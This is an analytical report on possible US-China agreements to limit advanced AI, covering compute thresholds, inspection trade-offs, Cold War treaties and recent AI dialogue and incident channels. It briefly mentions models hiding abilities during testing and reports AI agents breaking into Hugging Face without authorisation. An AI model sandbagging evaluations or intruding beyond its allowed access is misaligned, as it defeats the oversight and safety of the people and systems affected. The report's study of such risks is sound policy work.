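Governments could lower the limit on a schedule. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it allows the European Commission to change that number as technology advances. Two rivals would find this harder, because in the example they would have to halve the limit every year, and it would gradually come to cover universities and ordinary companies. They could instead base the rule on what a model can do, as measured by agreed tests. Such a rule would stay effective as algorithms improved, but it would depend on the quality of the tests, and a model may hide some of its abilities when it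 is tested.

Baker and colleagues accept that no limit on compute can hold back a particular capability forever. They see a limit as a way to monitor the most advanced systems and gain time to build defences before others can copy those systems. States that needed more time could restrict chip production or expensive experiments with algorithms, but this would greatly hinder legitimate research. A compute limit is therefore most useful in an agreement that includes a review date and a plan for using the time gained.

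### When inspection exposes too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states rarely agree to arms control because inspectors who see enough to catch a cheat may also see enough to help their own government win an arms race or a war. Fear of cheating, the common explanation, is incomplete in their view because a state can always prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

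They express this as two requirements, and an agreement has to meet both. The transparency requirement is that cheating must be a bad bet. If one leaves out the discount for delay, their condition is

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates, which a cheat loses if caught. G is what the cheat gains by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. If λ is 0.2, S is 20, G is 60 and k is 2, τ has to be at least 37.5%. If G is 90 instead, τ has to be at least 75%.

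The security requirement limits how much access the inspected state can allow. Beyond that limit, the inspecting state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the agreement. If the inspected state can safely allow only enough access for a 50% chance of detecting cheating, the two sides can reach the first of these agreements but not the second. If inspection exposed nothing of military value, they could always find a workable agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

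Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the naval treaties between the world wars, the Cold War and the inspections of Iraq before 2003. They add that false alarms make agreements harder to keep, because a state that complied may still be punished. Imprecise power meters would cause such false alarms.

AI fits the theory well in some respects. Vaynman and Volpe note in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that states want to limit the military uses of a technology without losing its civilian uses. A data centre can serve both uses on the same day, so an inspector has to look closely at the computation to tell them apart. The inspection would cover the things a rival would most like to steal, including model weights, training methods and customers' data. A copied model can run immediately on any suitable chips, whereas an inspector who learned how a missile worked would still need a factory to build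 one.

The locations of data centres are sensitive too, because a rival could use a list of inspection sites to choose targets, especially if governments take seriously the threat to sabotage each other's AI projects. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite a similar risk.

Other features of AI make the problem milder. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites that hold few unrelated secrets, and private firms own many of the largest data centres. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that inspections continue to put few unrelated secrets at risk. Like the battleships of the 1920s, large data centres are slow to build and hard to hide, so a limit on their number or size might need little inspection. But it would be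 a crude way to control what developers do inside them.

The best way to ease the trade-off is technical. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that sees everything and reports only whether a state has complied, but they warn that one side may doubt its impartiality or fear that the other will infiltrate it. The neutral data centre is meant to give that job to a machine whose memory and outgoing connections both sides control. If it worked, it would make detection likely with little exposure. The two governments would still have to trust the hardware, and neither has yet had to decide whether to put its best model inside.

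The trade-off is therefore mild for counting buildings, moderate for counting chips and severe for examining a training run, which is the check that matters most for a limit on development.

### Different meanings of safety

Better verification alone would not produce an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* observes that rivals must be open to a deal before the technical questions matter, and that each weighs the shared benefit against its wish for the best terms. One difficulty is that Washington, Brussels and Beijing would disagree about what the deal is for.

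American policy focuses mainly on catastrophic and military dangers. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs officials to test the most advanced systems for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and help with biological or nuclear weapons. It also calls for fewer regulations on AI. The EU defines the dangers more broadly. Article 1 of its AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law.

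China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services also require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Chinese officials can use it when discussing either an AI system that escapes human control or a banned political slogan.

These differences would affect even the easiest of the four steps, a shared vocabulary. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" can include a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. American officials might not want to report a biased hiring system to Beijing, and Chinese officials might want to report a chatbot that spreads forbidden views. A common incident form that covered all these cases would be of little use.

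Governments can agree on rules without sharing a definition of AI safety if their definitions overlap. The United States, China and the EU all signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which warns of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models. A Chinese standards committee listed weapons misuse and loss of control among AI's risks in 2024. An agreement limited to those dangers would let each government keep its own rules on rights or speech.

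Baker and colleagues think the same verification technology could eventually check rules ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to norms such as individual rights and truthfulness. Governments would have to decide in advance which tests the equipment may run. Otherwise, they might fear that a system built to look for weapons knowledge would later be used to look for political dissent.

### Knowledge that governments don't have

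In nuclear arms control, governments owned the weapons they negotiated over, but private firms build most advanced AI. Those firms' engineers know far more than diplomats about how a model was trained and how a developer might disguise a second training run. A government could therefore promise something its firms can't deliver, or rely on its firms for advice about rules that would cost them money.

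Chipmakers have a similar advantage. Nvidia and Huawei closely guard their chip designs, so adding new security features to AI chips might require their active help. Baker and colleagues report that chip companies face pressure to put speed ahead of security. Hardware specialists told the researchers that outside experts rarely get to test the chips thoroughly. Firms also make it harder to assign blame. If a Chinese company breaks a limit, Washington has to decide whether Beijing ordered the breach, tolerated it or didn't know about it.

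Governments can address much of this with law. They can require firms to declare their projects and admit inspectors, and the US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly they can act. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations. A government that stayed silent about a large violation on its territory would then look complicit. Separate monitoring devices would also reduce dependence on chip designers.

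Some firms might even gain. If a supplier could prove how a foreign customer used its chips, Washington might replace a ban on sales to a whole country with a limit on particular uses, and Nvidia could sell more. Developers have less to gain from a limit on training, because it would restrict their main product. They would probably cooperate only if the law required it or if they were confident that their competitors faced the same limit.

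### The politics of holding back

A politician who restrains a national industry faces the political consequences immediately, but the public may never see the disaster that the restraint prevented. Rivalry makes this worse because opponents can say that any limit helps the other side. Baker and colleagues cite American technology lobbyists who argued that strict safety rules would hand the country's lead to China, and members of Congress from both parties who opposed prominent safety proposals. China's government also retreated from stricter proposals, amid discussion that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. When either country hesitates, opponents of regulation in the other gain another argument.

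Coe and Vaynman think domestic opposition to arms control results largely from the trade-off between transparency and security. Hawks in one country reject any agreement that lets the other side cheat, while the other country refuses the inspections that would satisfy them. On this view, better verification would also reduce opposition at home, because a leader could show sceptics that the rival was holding back too.

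That reply answers only people who worry that the rival will cheat. A voter who wants the jobs from a new data centre, or a legislator who thinks the dangers are exaggerated, would still object to a limit even if the rival fully complied. An accident or attack might change more minds. Baker and colleagues note that international cooperation followed quickly after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 2001. They add that even after such a shock, states might agree only if they could check one another, and nobody can develop and test reliable sensors in a few weeks. Research done beforehand would give leaders an agreement they could sign when the politics changed.

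### What rivals could study together

Joint research is one way for rivals to start cooperating without accepting any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall and colleagues, compares the risks of cooperating in four areas of technical safety research, including the risks of exposing sensitive information, speeding up dangerous capabilities or giving a partner an opportunity to do harm. It identifies research on verification and on shared protocols, meaning common procedures for safety work, as potentially suitable for rivals. Cooperating on tests of whether a model can help build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is more delicate, because the questions and answers may contain secrets about the weapons.

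Verification is a promising subject for cooperation because tools such as better power meters don't make models more capable. Each side would also have the other's devices in its data centres, so both have a reason to examine the design. Baker and colleagues recommend devices that are as simple as possible, with open designs that both sides have checked and perhaps developed together.

The same openness could help cheaters, because engineers who know exactly how a sensor works can fool it more easily. Harack and colleagues suggest publishing the design of the equipment but keeping the content of the tests secret. Rivals could then build the neutral data centre together, and each could bring its own questions for the models inside.

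## What earlier agreements between rival blocs show

Governments that distrust each other have limited dangerous technologies before, usually while still competing in everything else. Between 1963 and 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests, a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on missiles and a ban on biological weapons. In 1987 both signed an agreement to protect the ozone layer. People who study AI have paid most attention to the nuclear cases. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI.

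### The test ban and what outsiders could detect

From 1953 to 1958 the American, Soviet and British governments carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. One American hydrogen bomb in 1954 was almost twice as powerful as expected, and its fallout gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness (Atomic Archive, *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*). Public alarm gave the governments one reason to stop these tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, shows that President Kennedy also wanted to hold back China's nuclear programme, while the Soviet Union feared a West German bomb.

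The talks aimed to ban all nuclear tests, but underground tests were an obstacle because they could look like earthquakes on monitoring instruments. The United States wanted 20 on-site inspections a year, enough to visit a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. It later considered 8 to 10 sufficient, and Kennedy was open to 5 or 6. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered 3, then none, then 2 or 3.

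The American figures imply about 100 unexplained tremors a year. If inspectors had picked at random, a single secret test would have had a 3% chance of a visit under the highest Soviet offer and a 5% chance under the lowest American demand. Inspectors would have improved those odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but two more visits would still have made little difference. The dispute was at least as much about letting foreigners in as about the number of visits. Khrushchev regarded more than three inspections as close to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and he later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". That fits the theory of Coe and Vaynman, in which inspections good enough to catch a cheat also expose too much.

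The treaty of August 1963 didn't require either side to admit inspectors, because each could watch for breaches with its own instruments. Its text, in NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963), bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country. After eight years of talks, the negotiators finished this narrower text in under two weeks. They also banned peaceful explosions in the same places, because no one could reliably tell them from weapon tests.

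The three governments stopped testing in the open air. France and China did not sign the treaty, and continued until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The superpowers moved their tests underground and made them routine, so the treaty did far more for public health than for disarmament. Radioactive material from some underground tests leaked across borders. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that Moscow thought the treaty covered only radioactive particles, while Washington thought it covered gases too. The two governments complained to each other privately and mostly kept the leaks out of the news, which protected the treaty but hid possible breaches from the public. An American official called this arrangement a "gentlemen's agreement".

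### Keeping the bomb from others

Rivals sometimes find it easier to restrict third parties than themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear material. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament.

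Both superpowers had earlier helped to spread nuclear technology. In the 1950s they shared it with allies such as France and China, then created the IAEA together to put safeguards on such help, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), a summary of research by Colgan and Miller. In the 1960s Washington planned a nuclear-armed NATO fleet, and Moscow objected to anything that would bring West Germany closer to the bomb. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American research organisation CNA, describes how the two governments settled the dispute between themselves from 1964 to 1966, and the fleet never sailed.

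The treaty left a gap, because companies and governments still competed to sell nuclear equipment. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe writes that this competition played a key role in India's nuclear programme and that by the 1970s other countries seemed likely to follow. After India's 1974 test, the main suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed on common export conditions and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

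Nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared might have them in the 1970s. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty worked because the superpowers colluded to coerce the few states that resisted. They could do this because most states complied voluntarily in exchange for the treaty's benefits. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* similarly describes a mix of threats and bribes, which the superpowers could tailor to each country's disputes with its neighbours.

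In a discussion published by ISSF, an online forum on security studies, the historian Leopoldo Nuti says he thinks this account gives too little weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the Soviet Union's success in matching the American arsenal, which left each country vulnerable to the other. The failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear activities, supports his view. Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the later treaty became possible only once both sides were vulnerable. If he is right, China is unlikely to accept a rule on AI that would preserve an American lead.

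### SALT I and the limits of counting

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in May 1972, when President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. One limited missile defences. The other, a five-year Interim Agreement, stopped both countries from building more fixed launchers for long-range land-based missiles and capped the number of missile launchers on submarines. The Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles, and the United States wanted to stop that growth. The Soviet Union gained recognition as an equal.

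Negotiators looked for limits they could check without entering the other country, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. They chose to limit launchers, which satellites could photograph. According to NTI's *SALT 1*, the agreement relies on "national technical means of verification" and forbids each side to interfere with the other's. It also lets both sides modernise the missiles they keep.

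That permission mattered because the United States was fitting its missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. A missile with three warheads still counted as one launcher, so the number of warheads could grow without any new launchers. Satellite photographs also left room for argument, because they could show a silo more easily than its purpose. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, lists alleged Soviet breaches, including new silos for launch control.

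*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that such agreements succeeded because they served several aims at once. Some supporters wanted disarmament, some a stable balance and others an advantage. The treaty on missile defences served all three aims throughout its life, so it didn't need a consensus about what arms control was for. By this reasoning, Washington and Beijing could sign the same AI rule for different reasons. But supporters who want an advantage will also look for something the rule still allows that is as useful to them as multiple warheads were.

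### A ban without inspectors

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain, which had given up its own, proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but provides for no routine inspections. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

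When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, it was beginning a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and foreign governments had no right to inspect the site. Much of the truth reached the West only through defectors. Slides from the University of Maryland (2013) name two of them. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main research institutes, was the first to defect, in 1989, seventeen years after the signing. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of the organisation above it, followed in 1992.

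The simplest explanation is that the Soviet Union cheated because it expected to get away with it. The main history of the programme, by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, adds that Soviet officials believed the United States was also cheating, partly because American intelligence had spread false stories about secret American weapons. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports their view that this error may have led to the great expansion of Soviet anthrax production. The error can't explain everything, because Soviet leaders had an offensive programme long before 1969. But it suggests that inspections can do more than catch cheats, since Soviet visitors to American laboratories might have found that there was no weapons programme to match.

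### Trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes how it made joining worthwhile. The protocol limits each member's production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Poorer countries got looser limits at first but eventually had to meet the same ones as rich countries. Since 1990, rich countries have paid for poorer countries' compliance through a fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Members report their own figures, which others can compare with trade records.

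The protocol also bans trade with non-members in the chemicals and in products that contain them. Punishing outsiders often hurts the country that does it, so outsiders may doubt the threat. This ban protected members, because without it production would have moved to countries outside the treaty. Barrett writes that the threat was enough and the parties never had to impose the ban. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* gives a slightly different account, in which India joined in 1992 after its inability to trade with members had shrunk its potential export market. In both accounts, trade and the promised payments mattered.

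The OECD reports that 163 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 1997, and praises the protocol's procedure for tightening controls step by step. Barrett judges that by 1998 it was clear the ozone layer would be protected, but he warns that the starting conditions were unusually good. Ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes cost little by comparison, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to sell the replacements.

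The protocol's drafters had also intended to ban goods made using the chemicals, even if the goods contained none. The plan was abandoned after experts judged it impracticable, because a customs officer could not tell from a circuit board how the factory had made it. Safety rules for AI would often concern how a developer trained a model, which is just as invisible in the finished product. Members of an AI agreement could still refuse AI services from developers in countries that stayed out, but they would struggle to refuse every drug, design or piece of software that those services had helped to produce.

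Trade restrictions can also deepen the division between blocs. From 1949 the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, brought together the United States, most of its NATO allies and later Japan to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It had no founding treaty and worked by unanimous consent. Members often disagreed about what to ban, and some firms evaded the controls. In the 1980s, companies in Japan and Norway were found to have sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. CoCom still succeeded in keeping its members cooperating for decades, but it widened the divide with the Soviet bloc, whose planners responded by copying Western computers and stealing designs.

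India could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by joining and giving up CFCs. The Soviet Union had no comparable way to escape the Western export controls run through CoCom, which lasted until 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Today's chip controls on China are more like CoCom's, because China cannot end them by adopting a safety rule.

### How far AI resembles these cases

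The five agreements differed in ways that affect any comparison with AI. The entries here are rough judgements:

| | Test ban | Non-proliferation | SALT I | Biological weapons | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose consent was essential | Three governments | Two, then most others | Two | Every state with a programme | Main producers, then everyone |
| Who owned the technology | States | States and some firms | States | States; firms for medicine | Firms |
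| Could outsiders see a breach? | Yes, above ground | Partly | Yes, for launchers | No | Mostly |
| Civilian value of the technology | Low | High | Low | High | High, but replaceable |
| Effect of technical change | Underground testing continued | Enrichment became easier to hide | Multiple warheads weakened the limit | Cheats gained new methods | Substitutes helped |
| Agreement about the danger | Strong on fallout | Strong between the superpowers | Partial | Weak in practice | Strong |

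The small number of leading actors is the feature of AI that most favours an agreement. The United States and China host most of the leading developers, so a deal between two governments could cover much of the field, as SALT I did. But outsiders may matter more for AI than they did for the test ban, which could work without France and China because the superpowers had done most of the testing. A single outsider that trained a dangerous model might cause as much harm as a larger group.

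Private ownership is less new than writers on the nuclear analogy suggest. Private firms made CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol won them over by opening a market for substitutes as it closed the old one. A rule requiring safety tests might likewise win over developers that are good at passing them, but a limit on the most capable models would leave developers with no obvious substitute to sell.

AI is harder to observe than missiles but easier to observe than biological weapons. Large data centres are visible from outside, as missile launchers are, but their use is as hard to see as the work inside a laboratory. Hatz reviews works that propose controlling chips the way governments control uranium. In one of them, Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that published model weights have no nuclear counterpart.

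Because AI has civilian value, restricting it means giving up more than in most of the five cases. SALT I did not require anyone to give up a commercial product. The Non-Proliferation Treaty separated nuclear weapons from nuclear power and offered states help with nuclear power in return for forgoing weapons. Negotiators cannot separate AI's benefits from its dangers as neatly, since a model that helps a chemist may also help a poisoner. They may have to forbid some harmless activities along with harmful ones, as the test ban did.

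AI also changes faster than missile technology did. Equipping missiles with multiple warheads took years of engineering and required new missiles, whereas a developer can improve an algorithm in weeks and run it on the same chips. Frequent revision could help an agreement keep up. The parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted or amended it seven times in its first 11 years, but AI negotiators would need to work much faster.

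The most important difference between AI and these earlier cases may be that rival governments agreed about the earlier dangers. Scientists could measure radioactive strontium in food and ozone in the stratosphere, so governments could judge the danger without relying on a rival's claims. They had also seen what a nuclear weapon did to Hiroshima. AI has produced serious incidents but no comparable evidence of the catastrophe that a limit on development would be meant to prevent.

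### Whether the analogies guide or mislead

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends the nuclear comparison on the grounds that the risks are of similar scale, nuclear arms control offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building verification, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas. It accepts that other precedents, such as chemical weapons treaties, also offer lessons. Hatz goes further, arguing that an analogy can help even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence, helps governments avoid designs that failed, and reminds them that leaders once seriously discussed giving an international body a monopoly over a technology.

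Hatz describes Ding's work on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Rivals who want to cooperate on AI safety should therefore probably begin with methods they can explain without exposing their systems.

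Critics reply that AI is a general-purpose technology in private hands and that it changes too fast for an agency like the IAEA. Comparisons can also wrongly suggest that agreement is normal. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz cites, point out that the early nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can separate its general lessons from what happened by chance. The five agreements are also a biased sample, because historians write less about treaties that governments never signed. Coe and Vaynman found that arms control is exceedingly rare. These cases are therefore better evidence of how an agreement could work, or fail, than of how likely one is.

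Earlier agreements are also a poor guide to timing. In a 2026 book summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can open the way to arms control. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that agreements are possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones. The test ban came ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but it also drew on eight years of talks. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a limit that negotiators proposed at the start of such talks would be 256 times too high by the time they signed.

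## What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. By early December 2026, the two governments had one written understanding on military AI, which covers only nuclear weapons, and had promised in writing to set up a dialogue and an incident channel. Their other reported agreements are known only from officials' remarks.

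| Leaders' meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Written: humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written: the same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Written: nothing on AI | Spoken: the leaders agreed to a dialogue between governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | Written: a dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents" | Written: a dialogue and a channel for "AI incidents" |
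| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken: humans involved in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | Written: Xi calls for coordination on safety and for human control |

### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments wanted different things from the Geneva talks. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing used the talks partly to try to steady the whole relationship, as it had once used climate talks. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

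In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was probably an easy promise, since no leader is likely to want a machine to make that decision. Among other things, it still allows an AI system to detect an apparent missile launch and recommend a response, as long as a person gives the order. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* nonetheless described the Lima statement in 2026 as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel ended with the change of American president, mainly because of who had staffed it.

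Interest in talks revived in the spring of 2026. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper report from the week of the Beijing summit, describes quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Officials told the newspaper that Anthropic's powerful new model, Mythos, had alarmed both governments. One person who had urged Trump's team during the transition to resume the dialogue found little interest then, but said that this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

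The two governments then described the summit differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House may have left AI out because the document was written for American workers and farmers, or because it had not yet settled its position. The White House confirmed the dialogue in writing in September.

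### The September texts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains the same two AI promises but uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI".

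Trump prefers that term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026) reports that, according to the American text, both countries agreed to use it for "applicable technologies". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept its own. The difference could affect what the channel covers. The Trump administration uses SI as another name for AI, but researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. An official who used the researchers' meaning could decide that a break-in by an ordinary model was not an SI incident and needed no warning.

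Both texts leave the practical questions open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Neither government promised to limit what its firms or armed forces do. According to the Chinese text, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That memorandum might matter more than the AI channel if an accident looked like an attack.

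Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the two countries may not be able to achieve much more than these results. He told a panel, in remarks quoted by VOA, that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

On 10 November, ahead of the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods would begin the first of the four steps towards agreement, which is to develop a shared vocabulary and common tests.

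Trump and Xi met for an hour, as Ng reported. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. This account mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel, and it does not discuss military AI. On the same day, the two leaders and Vladimir Putin issued a statement in which they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The statement, which Xinhua printed in full in *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

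American officials described a much broader agreement. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

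Bessent's statement also combines two different rules. A ship's defence system that fires by itself at an incoming missile would break a rule about "any military decisions" but could comply with one about "major military actions". The narrower rule fits American plans better. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

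"Involved" is vague too. It could mean that a person gives the order, or only that someone approved a plan hours earlier. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned in an interview with VOA that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments say clearly which decisions humans must make. Each country would also struggle to check whether the other was following such a rule, because an attack looks much the same from outside whether or not a person approved it.

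Trump himself told reporters at a press conference on 20 November that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), an NPR report, notes that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. An aggregator's story, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), is a less safe source than the press conference. It quotes him as having told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and that the two leaders "didn't get into the definition".

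These remarks are hard to reconcile with Trump's speech to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, where he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He also said that it had "some bad elements" and needed watching. He may object only to rules made by international bodies and accept ones that he and Xi settle between them, but opposing "anything to control" the technology would exclude most guardrails, including bilateral ones. He told Fox News that he wanted "moderate regulations" as long as they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

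At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi asked for more than that, calling for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He has not said publicly what China would give up to get them.

Each country's position suits its interests. The United States is ahead, so it would lose more from a rule that slowed both equally. Bessent argues that American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China is behind in chips and might gain from rules that restrained the leader. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent would probably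 agree, since he said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will have to divide their attention between AI, the tariff cuts and the trade truce. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that the United States had removed much of the substance from the summit's own agenda.

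### What a working incident channel needs

The September texts include a promise of a channel, but setting up a telephone line is easier than making a warning useful. The experts whom VOA interviewed describe several things that have to be in place first.

1. **Reporting by firms at home.** A government cannot pass on what nobody has told it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both countries would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents. The companies also have to notice them. When agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had already made the break-in public.

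2. **A shared threshold.** Triolo expects one trigger to be an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's trigger would bring earlier warnings, but many would turn out to be trivial, and a duty officer who receives ten trivial warnings a week will be slow to react to the eleventh. Chan's would produce fewer warnings, some of them too late. The governments could use both, with a routine notice for entry and an urgent call for harm.

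3. **Named technical contacts.** Someone on each side has to be able to read a server log at three in the morning and know whom to call. Triolo suggests dedicated staff in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. The fate of the Geneva channel is a reason to put them in a permanent office, where they would keep their posts when the president changes.

4. **Protection of sensitive information.** A useful warning explains how the agent got in, which may also show what the model can do and how to repeat the attack. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how the two sides protect such details. They could agree to send only what the other needs to stop the damage, such as the addresses and accounts the agent used, and promise not to publish it or use it for spying.

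5. **A route to leaders.** Technical staff can deal with most accidents. But if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, word should reach both leaders quickly, says Melanie Sisson of Brookings. The staff need written authority to raise the alarm without waiting for several ministries to agree.

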